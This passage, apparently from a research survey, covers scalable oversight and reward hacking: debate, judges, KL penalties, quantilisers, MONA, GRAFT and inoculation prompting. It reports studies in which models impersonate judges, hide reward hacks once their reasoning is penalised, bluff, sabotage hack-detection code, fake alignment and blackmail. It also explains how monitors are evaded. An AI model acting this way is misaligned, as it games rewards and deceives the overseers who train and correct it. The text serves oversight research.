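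In weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model on labels from an unaided weaker model, hoping that the strong model will use what it already knows to do better than its teacher. In 2023, Burns and colleagues showed that this can work. It would probably work best when the weak model's mistakes follow no pattern. If a weak reviewer mislabels a random 10% of fixes, the simplest rule that fits its labels may still be to approve fixes that work. But if the reviewer misses every refund fault, a strong model can learn to miss them too, as Christiano's instrumental policy would.

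### Debate and its guarantee

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced debate, a method in which two models argue for opposing answers and take turns replying to each other. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, so each model has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. For example, a model arguing that a coupon fix is unsafe needs to find only one refund that fails.

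Irving and colleagues proved that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Many of these problems are thought to be too hard for the judge to solve alone, or even to check from a written proof.

A judge can settle a dispute over work too large to check in full because it has to follow only one line of the dispute. Suppose a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for 20 levels. The bottom level then has 10^20 claims. If the top claim is false, at least one claim on the level below must be false, and the opponent attacks that one. After 20 steps, the judge has a single small claim to check.

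The proof assumes that the opponent can always find the false claim. In 2020, Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit this assumption with an obfuscated argument. The debater offers, say, a hundred steps, at least one of which must be wrong, but neither side can tell which. If only one is wrong, an opponent who attacks a step at random has a 1% chance of hitting it. The judge cannot tell this argument from a long but sound one. Guan and Hou give the example of a simple arithmetic claim that a debater breaks into hard problems in number theory.

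Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with such arguments. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the subclaim whose estimate it rates as least accurate. They repeat this on that subclaim until they reach a claim simple enough to check.

The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the hidden error. If one of a hundred steps is wrong and nobody knows which, it can give each step a 99% probability of being correct and still doubt the conclusion. If the prover can't locate the error either, it has no misjudged probability to exploit.

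The guarantee still has demanding conditions. The estimator must respond almost optimally to the prover, and the claim must break down into pieces the judge can check within a manageable number of levels. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. A chain of a hundred independent steps is unstable. If each step has a 99% probability of holding, the whole chain has a 37% probability, but at 98% per step this falls to 13%. An honest prover whose true claim rests on such a chain may therefore lose. Arguments that software is safe are often unstable in this way, because one faulty function can break the whole program.

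Guan and Hou made the first full attempt to train language models with this protocol. The prover and the estimator started as copies of a model with 1 billion parameters and argued about answers to reading-comprehension questions, while stronger commercial models checked the final claims. Training rewarded the estimator for accurate probabilities and the prover for exposing inaccurate ones. Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better.

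The paper attributes the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, rather than to scale. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Training barely changed the prover, whose KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat. The debates were also shallow, and none of the tests involved obfuscated arguments. The results show that small models can't yet play this game, but not whether the game would favour the truth if models could play it.

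### Critics as a source of reward labels

Much of the early evidence for debate came from experiments that hid a source text from the judge, so debaters could help simply by quoting it. Elasky and colleagues instead showed the judge the whole task and the proposed answer, and tested whether debate helped it label the answer correct or incorrect. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles with known solutions.

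In one version of debate, a strong model proposes an answer and argues for it. The same model, acting as a critic, says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model then gives the verdict. The comparison method is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. The scores are the average of two F1 scores, one for labelling correct answers and one for incorrect answers.

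| Task | Debater | Judge | Change from consultancy to debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. In the three pairings that improved, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points. During training, each false positive rewards a wrong answer.

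Debate helped when the critic was better at spotting wrong answers than a judge who saw only the answer, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic had no such advantage, and a review of transcripts found that its presence made the judge less careful. The judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in 16–31% under debate. Because there were only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

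Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. Where debate helped, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own, so a developer who trusted the critic could have got labels of about the same quality by using its verdicts directly. The judge is useful mainly as a safeguard against a critic that lies, but nobody had trained the critic to lie in these experiments.

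Better labels for a fixed set of answers also don't guarantee better training, because a model under training can adapt to its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model played both a solver, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which criticised it. The judge voted eight times on whether the solution's final answer was correct. If six votes were yes, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In these runs, the researchers used the answer key only to measure results. For comparison, they also trained the model with the answer key as the reward.

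| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. More importantly, accuracy then held up as training continued, whereas it fell with the judge alone. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't rely on stopping training before it falls.

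The solver trained against the judge alone learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When training included a critic, the solver did not develop this behaviour.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training would probably lead to judge hacking. The critic was also told to confirm correct solutions. It did so early in training but rarely by the end, because the reward overrode the instruction.

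When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to under 50 words, the critic learned to bluff and invent quotations. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy reached with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter more in training than in labelling finished answers, at least when the judge is weak.

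Debate needed more training steps than the judge alone, so the two methods were not compared after equal amounts of training. Extra steps would not have helped the judge-only version, though, because its accuracy was already falling. A larger uncertainty is whether the benefit carries over to work with no clear right answer, where a judge has less to check an objection against.

### People and models as judges of debates

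People may respond to debate differently from language models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of 100 disputes about little-known science and technology. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view of the general topic.

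After the debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a single consultant arguing for one assigned statement, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining people's post-debate votes, weighted by confidence, gave an accuracy of 65.3%.

The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because the participants began below the 50% expected from guessing, and even random changes of mind would have moved them towards 50%. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and random guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers about 9% of the time. The experiment is decent evidence that debate makes people revise wrong beliefs, but weaker evidence that it makes them reliable judges.

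Results for language models varied widely. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When a prompt gave the judges false beliefs, debate helped some judges and hurt others. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The paper's title is too sweeping, since some models improved, but a developer couldn't assume that a given model would.

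Debates can also sway people for reasons unrelated to the truth. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and then name the culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add length, jargon, logical fallacies or an emphasis on early impressions. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study had too few participants to establish an effect for any one technique.

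The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. This selection probably makes the effect larger than a typical rhetorical trick would produce. But training would select arguments in much the same way, by reinforcing those that win. The techniques worked for whichever side used them, true or false, so their effects might cancel out if both debaters learned them, though the study didn't test that.

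A judge may also know too little to follow the argument. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, studied expert-level questions on which two strong models gave different answers and at least one was right. When each model had to defend its original answer in a standard debate, weaker judges were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two answers. When the models instead looked for the specific step on which they disagreed and were allowed to change their answers, the judges' accuracy rose to 62.1%.

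The improvement depends on the models being honest. In the paper's mathematical account, a judge nearly always accepts an answer once both models agree on it, so accuracy depends almost entirely on the models. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest models could defeat both methods. Their approach makes good use of trustworthy advisers, but it is not a way to supervise a model that might be lying.

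### Judging alone and deferring

Whether assistance helps depends on what it is compared with. Many studies compare debate with consultancy, in which a consultant argues for an answer the researchers assign, and that answer is wrong half the time. A judge who always agrees with the consultant is right only 50% of the time, and the more persuasive the consultant is, the closer the judge's accuracy gets to 50%, so debate can beat this baseline without being very useful.

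A fairer test compares the assisted judge with two controls. The first is the same judge given only the question and the answer, which shows what the assistance adds. The second is a judge who accepts whatever the model says, which shows whether the assisted judge does better than the model alone.

Deferring is hard to beat when the model is usually right. Take questions with two possible answers, and let a be the share the model gets right. The judge overturns a share c of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. The judge does better than deferring only if

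$$(1-a)\,c > a\,f$$

If a model is right 75% of the time, a judge who catches 30% of its errors must overturn fewer than 10% of its correct answers to improve overall accuracy. If the model is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to about 1.6%.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which judges failed this test. In the first, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban after talking to GPT-3.5, which they knew was usually but not always right. The model alone got 75% of the questions right, and the people it assisted got 71%. Half of the participants had first read arguments from the model for both answers. This brought no overall benefit, although in an exploratory analysis these participants did better than the others when the model was wrong.

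In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had much more time. Each worked through 48 questions, seeing GPT-4's answer and then researching online for about 20 minutes per question. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Participants who also received research suggestions from GPT-4 scored 73%, and the rest scored 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

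In an earlier, more encouraging study by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they could and deferred to the model on the rest. The 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias* points out that this strategy stops being meaningful oversight as models improve, because there is less and less that people know and the model doesn't. Both experiments used old models and very simple forms of help, so they don't rule out better methods.

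The same control helps interpret the human results of Carro and colleagues. GPT-5.2, asked about the same disputes without any debate, was right about 85% of the time, so participants would have done far better by copying its answers than the 57.6% they reached through debate. Deferring to the model works there because it has no incentive to mislead anyone about supersonic aircraft, but deferring would not protect a user from an agent that hides a refund fault.

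Deferring also provides no useful training reward, because a judge who accepts every answer gives them all the same score. A judge who is no more accurate overall may still provide useful rewards if they reject wrong answers more often than right ones. Studies should therefore report how often judges accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones, as well as overall accuracy.

### A widening gap in ability

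Oversight that works today may fail when the supervised model is much more capable than its judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how fast it fails by having language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in rating into a chance of winning:

$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{opponent}} - E_{\text{overseer}})/400}}$$

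For each game, every model received one rating as overseer and another as opponent. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. The researchers fitted lines showing how these ratings changed with general ability, measured by the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two answers.

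They also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a still stronger one. Smaller steps make each stage easier, but every stage must succeed. If two stages each succeed 70% of the time, both succeed only 49% of the time. The estimates below assume the best number of stages for a 400-point gap in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
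|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap widens. Debate looks best only because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better at debate, while stronger debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, the game closest to reviewing a coding agent's work, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers more often planted a working fault, though they didn't hide their faults any better.

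These success rates are extrapolated from the fitted lines, not measured. The 10% for Backdoor Code seems hard to reconcile with the game results, in which even the strongest attackers did not clearly win more than half the time against the weakest overseers. The models were also following instructions to act as adversaries, and a model that had learned to deceive might behave differently.

The gap between judge and model may not be the best predictor of failure. In Wang's experiments, how thoroughly a model fooled its judge depended most clearly on how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start. In one planned comparison, a judge with a larger lead over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a more accurate judge with a smaller lead. However, twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. All but one of the judges were at least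 as large as the model they graded, so the experiments barely cover judges weaker than the systems they supervise, which is the case that matters most for scalable oversight.

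## Optimising an imperfect signal without exploiting its errors

Even with help, reviewers approve some bad work, and so do tests, so developers have to train on scores they know are partly wrong. They can limit how strongly training optimises the score. They can also use a monitor, a program or model that flags unwanted behaviour in a system's transcripts, and treat flagged attempts differently. But using a monitor badly can teach a system to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect.

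### KL penalties and early stopping

For a single task, the policy that does best under the usual KL penalty, with weight β, has a simple form. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of producing output y, and r(y) is the reward for y, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Two outputs with the same reward therefore keep their original odds relative to each other, whatever β is. In the earlier example, the starting model uses a shortcut in 1% of attempts, shortcuts always pass, and genuine attempts pass 60% of the time, so genuine passes outnumber shortcuts by about 59 to 1. With β at 0.1, perfect training would eliminate almost all the failures but keep that ratio, so shortcuts would make up only 1.7% of attempts.

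Now suppose the task is so hard that genuine attempts pass one time in a thousand. Shortcuts outnumber genuine passes by 10 to 1 from the start, and perfect training raises them to about 91% of attempts. The KL penalty is therefore least effective against shortcuts on tasks the model can't solve without them. A real network also uses the same parameters for every task, so shortcuts learned on impossible tasks can spread to easy ones. Removing tasks with broken tests may help more than adjusting β.

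In Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given divergence. It did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence, so its effect was like that of stopping training early.

To stop training at the right moment, developers need some measure besides the training score. If experts reviewed 100 attempts at regular intervals, they would often miss a real fall of 5 percentage points in the share of good attempts, because when that share is about 70%, the difference between two such samples has a standard error of 6.5 points. Ordinary performance scores can also mislead. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments with deliberate loopholes, such as a score field that the model could edit. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes, sometimes while their standard scores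 held steady or improved.

### Quantilisers

A KL limit restricts how far a policy moves on average, so a rare harmful action can still become common. In 2016, Taylor proposed an alternative called a quantiliser. It takes actions from an ordinary source, such as a record of what human programmers do or the starting model's outputs, ranks them by proxy score, and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

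Suppose that 1 in 1,000 ordinary actions is harmful and q is 0.01. Out of 100,000 ordinary actions, 100 are harmful, and the quantiliser keeps the top 1,000. In the worst case, the proxy ranks all the harmful actions at the top, and they make up 100 of the 1,000. The chance of a harmful choice is therefore at most 10%. In general, if p is the harmful share of ordinary actions,

$$P(\text{harmful}) \le \frac{p}{q}$$

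In this worst case, an agent that always took the highest-scoring action would choose a harmful one every time. Raising q to 0.1 would lower the bound to 1%, but the chosen actions would score lower on average.

The quantiliser with q at 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from ordinary behaviour. Another policy with the same divergence could choose harmful actions about 75% of the time, because it could differ from ordinary behaviour only in how often it chooses them. Best-of-n selection is much closer to the quantiliser than to this policy. If an agent draws 100 ordinary actions and takes the highest-scoring one, the chance of harm is at most 9.5%.

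The bound is useful only if the starting model's ordinary behaviour is safe. If the model already takes shortcuts in 1% of attempts, setting q to 0.01 gives a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. Risk also accumulates over a long task. If an agent quantilises ten commands separately, each with a worst-case 10% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful command can reach 65%.

The same limit applies to the probability of good actions. If one ordinary attempt in a million fixes a difficult bug, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such an attempt. Quantilisers are therefore useful when work like a good programmer's best is enough, but not when the user needs something no ordinary attempt would achieve.

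### Pessimism across several reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and trust a high score only when the models agree. Suppose three reward models give an honest coupon fix 6, 5 and 5, and a misleading one 12, 3 and 3. The misleading fix has the higher average, 6 against 5.3, because one model badly overrates it. The honest fix ranks higher if developers compare the lowest scores instead, 5 against 3. A less strict method takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement.

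In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong. For best-of-n selection, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement among its models nearly eliminated overoptimisation. In reinforcement learning, both methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

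Pessimism can't correct an error that all the models share. If every rater missed the same refund fault, every reward model trained on their labels will probably miss it too. Later in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. Ensembles whose members had separate early training did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage, which suggests that the members need to make different mistakes. Pessimism can also discard good ideas along with bad ones, because reward models may disagree about a fix simply because it is unusual.

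### Judging each step by foresight

Some cheating takes several steps. A coding agent that writes tests and then code to pass them can make its later work easier by writing weak tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each step with the rewards that follow. If 95% of solutions pass weak tests and 60% pass strict ones, writing weak tests raises the average reward by 0.35.

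In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), which removes the credit an agent would otherwise get for setting up its own future rewards. Each step earns only its immediate reward plus the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the step is likely to be later. For example, an agent might write tests and then code to pass them. If the overseer gives strict tests an approval score of 0.8 and weak tests 0.3, training favours strict tests, even if the code would pass weak ones more easily.

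Farquhar and colleagues tried this with a language model that wrote its own tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, while training with MONA avoided this and produced better solutions. In a simpler experiment, an agent pushed boxes into a hole in view of a camera. The designers wanted it to push in only one box. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with a box and then push in more, but an agent trained with MONA pushed in one.

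MONA also avoids the failure in the three-state example of means and ends, where a far-sighted agent waited at the means forever. An agent that looks only at the next step would move on to the end, since the end has a higher anticipated value. Approval can therefore safely reflect what a step leads to, as long as the agent doesn't add up approval over time.

In return, developers give up strategies that work for reasons nobody foresees. If reorganising the order module first would make later fixes succeed more often, ordinary training could discover this from results, but MONA would reinforce it only if the overseer expected the benefit. The overseer also has to judge each step before seeing how the attempt turns out, because if approval depended on the final tests passing, the system would again be rewarded for writing weak tests. This rules out hindsight feedback, which helps reveal slow-acting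 faults. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a function that returns the expected totals, and the overseer can still approve a bad step that looks convincing.

### Penalties for detected cheating

A more direct remedy is to penalise a system whenever a monitor detects cheating. Suppose that editing the test files or hard-coding the answers earns a reward of 1, genuine attempts average 0.6, and the monitor detects only the edits. Any penalty above 0.4 makes editing the tests less rewarding than genuine attempts. But hard-coding still earns 1 however large the penalty is, so training can replace one shortcut with the other.

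A penalty can also change how openly a model discusses its shortcuts. Many language models write out their reasoning before acting, and monitors can read it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. Over the run, hacking-related wording became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

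If those solution features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring only the wording would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also quotes the report's finding that talk about hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run without the pressure on the model's reasoning. This makes the penalty the likely cause of the drop, though the evidence comes from two small runs. Cheng adds that Gemini models have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models, so the effect might be smaller in other models. At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so reading the reasoning remained useful. Google gives the result as an example of why it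 does not penalise what its models write there. Developers who do not penalise the reasoning can still use it to find loopholes in their tests and fix them.

### Routing what the monitor catches

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, propose a way to use a monitor without making it part of the reward. Their method is called GRAFT, for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning. It trains flagged behaviour into a separate part of the network and then removes that part:

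1. The developers freeze the original model's parameters and add two equal sets of new neurons, called adapters, throughout the network. The "retain" adapter is meant to hold wanted behaviour, and the "forget" adapter unwanted behaviour.
2. The model attempts tasks with both adapters on and receives the usual reward. A monitor flags some of the attempts but doesn't change their rewards.
3. Attempts that the monitor did not flag update both adapters. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
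4. Alongside this, the developers train the model with only the retain adapter on, using tasks that don't allow the cheating. These "anchor" tasks give the model practice in the form it will have after training.
5. At the end, the developers delete the forget adapter.

A hidden shortcut earns no more than one the monitor catches, so training does not reward the model for evading the monitor. GRAFT also changes the baseline that training compares attempts against. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task. Two are flagged shortcuts that each earn 1, one is an honest success that earns 1, and one is an honest failure that earns 0. Ordinary training would compare the honest success with the group average of 0.75. GRAFT leaves out the flagged attempts, which lowers the baseline to 0.5 and reinforces the honest success more strongly.

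The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on an arithmetic game. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once, and return both its solution and the function that tested it. It received the reward if the solution passed that test, so it could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, removing the check that each number appeared only once, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every test that always passed and nothing else.

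| Training method | Cheating when possible | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Most attempts | Two of three runs collapsed |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | About 26% | The model stopped using the flagged shortcut and removed the number check instead |
| Both adapters updated on every attempt, one then deleted | About 22% | Solved about as many problems as with GRAFT |
| GRAFT | Nearly zero | Solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the base model |

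Ward and colleagues measured problem-solving on a version of the game that made cheating impossible. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the penalised model was honest, since it never used the shortcut the monitor could detect. With GRAFT, the model used that shortcut in up to 38% of attempts before the researchers deleted the forget adapter. Deleting an adapter without first sorting the updates left much more cheating.

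These results don't show that GRAFT could remove undetected cheating that had already become common. The model could earn its reward by replacing the test, so it had little incentive to try the shortcuts the monitor missed, and they never became common. They might have become common if they had earned more reward.

Ward and colleagues also trained a model with 135 million parameters in six toy environments, where it did use undetected shortcuts during training. In one, the model answered questions such as the colour of a banana and received a small bonus for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor detected every word except "indeed". When trained with a penalty, the model learned to add "indeed" consistently. Across the six environments, GRAFT reduced cheating, including kinds the monitor missed, more than any other method tested. In these experiments, however, the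 anchor training also used a penalty.

In a further experiment, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding attempts from Terminal-Wrench, half of which contained reward hacking. They labelled only a fifth of the hacks. They tested the trained models on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told them to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated, while a model trained only on honest examples cheated in roughly 30% of tasks. Without that prompt, most methods cheated in fewer than about 5% of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run. The researchers also acknowledge that an agent that ignores an explicit request to look for loopholes isn't necessarily doing what its user wants.

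GRAFT has other weaknesses. Useful skills can end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed, and penalties often produced better performance on the intended task. If the model cheats in every attempt, it produces no honest work to learn from. Without anchor training on tasks that rule out cheating, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of the six toy environments, and such tasks may be hard to find for realistic work. The reinforcement learning experiments used small models, single-step tasks and simple rule-based monitors, in settings the researchers had chosen because penalties failed there. The experiments did not measure how often penalties fail in practice.

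### When reward hacking affects other behaviour

Cheating that isn't prevented may affect a model's behaviour beyond the tasks that rewarded it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that training a language model to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws to users could make it give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Later that year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage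 the code in 12% of attempts. Standard safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but some misbehaviour remained when it used tools to carry out tasks.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the spread in a simpler setting. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose incorrect tests would fail a correct program, and gave it hints about how to cheat. They then measured how often it misbehaved in other ways, such as blackmailing someone to stop a new monitoring system or framing a colleague. This misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

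Learning to cheat in training doesn't always lead to wider misbehaviour. When researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding tasks that allowed cheating, both cheated frequently but showed almost no misbehaviour elsewhere. Unlike the models that did misbehave more widely, these two had no prior information about the cheats and trained on more varied tasks, but nobody has established which difference mattered.

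Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer a partial explanation for the spread. They found that general misalignment fitted the training data better than misbehaviour confined to one subject, and was more robust to small changes in the model. Adding a KL penalty made the model learn the narrow version instead. *Selective Generalization* reports that a KL penalty on examples of aligned behaviour protected that behaviour better than more sophisticated methods, and that simply mixing such examples into the training data was not enough. However, more protection for aligned behaviour meant less improvement in the skills being trained. A developer could use this kind of penalty to keep a coding agent's answers to ordinary questions close to the starting model's while its coding changed.

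### Inoculation prompting

MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread of misbehaviour mainly by changing the model's instructions about cheating. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, then remove it before deployment. For example, they might tell a coding agent that its only aim is to make the tests pass. Special-casing the tests then follows the instructions, so learning to do it need not make the agent more deceptive in general.

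*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with training data in which a model always writes capitalised Spanish. If the training prompt accounts for the Spanish, the model can learn to capitalise without learning to switch languages, so that after training it writes capitalised English.

In experiments on reward hacking, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that a single line in the training prompt reduced wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of training attempts. Jose and Stastny found that inoculated models behaved about as well outside coding as models that had never learned to cheat. One of their prompts included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude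 Mythos Preview.

Inoculation can also reduce the cheating itself. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to imitate programs that all contained reward hacks. The model hacked less and solved more problems when trained with an inoculation prompt than without one. Two of the four prompts made it a better solver than it had been before training, probably because the examples still taught correct syntax and how to follow instructions. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested two models in the arithmetic game that Ward and colleagues later used. Both cheated in nearly every training attempt with the added prompt and almost never once it was removed.

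In their own comparison, however, Ward and colleagues found that inoculation reduced cheating without eliminating it, and that the inoculated model solved fewer problems than the GRAFT model. When only half the prompts allowed cheating, the two methods did equally well. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* also cites a study by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Permitting a model to cheat can also make it learn to cheat sooner.

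It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the prompt's content. Riché and Warncke attribute part of the effect to a different cause, which is that a model may associate the behaviour with any fixed text that accompanies it in training. The content also seems to matter, since Wichers and colleagues found that instructions unrelated to reward hacking worked much worse. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment in three models from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and that prompts calling for the unwanted trait reduced it more than placebo prompts did.

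If a model learns to associate bad behaviour with its training prompt, similar text may trigger that behaviour later. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt calling the model "a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model gave almost no misaligned answers under ordinary conditions, but it did give them under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which did not have this effect on the original model.

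Even a prompt with the opposite meaning could trigger the behaviour. In another experiment, training on details from Hitler's biography led models to call themselves Hitler in 31% of answers to a specially formatted question. Inoculation with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. The models also called themselves Hitler at a substantial rate when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A coding agent inoculated with permission to exploit tests might similarly exploit them when a careful user tells it not to.

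Most of these experiments trained models on text written by another model. Companies that use reinforcement learning train a model largely on its own attempts, which may be safer. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt asking for them. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the original prompt still produced misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Prompts with a similar form but a harmless or opposite meaning no longer produced misaligned answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

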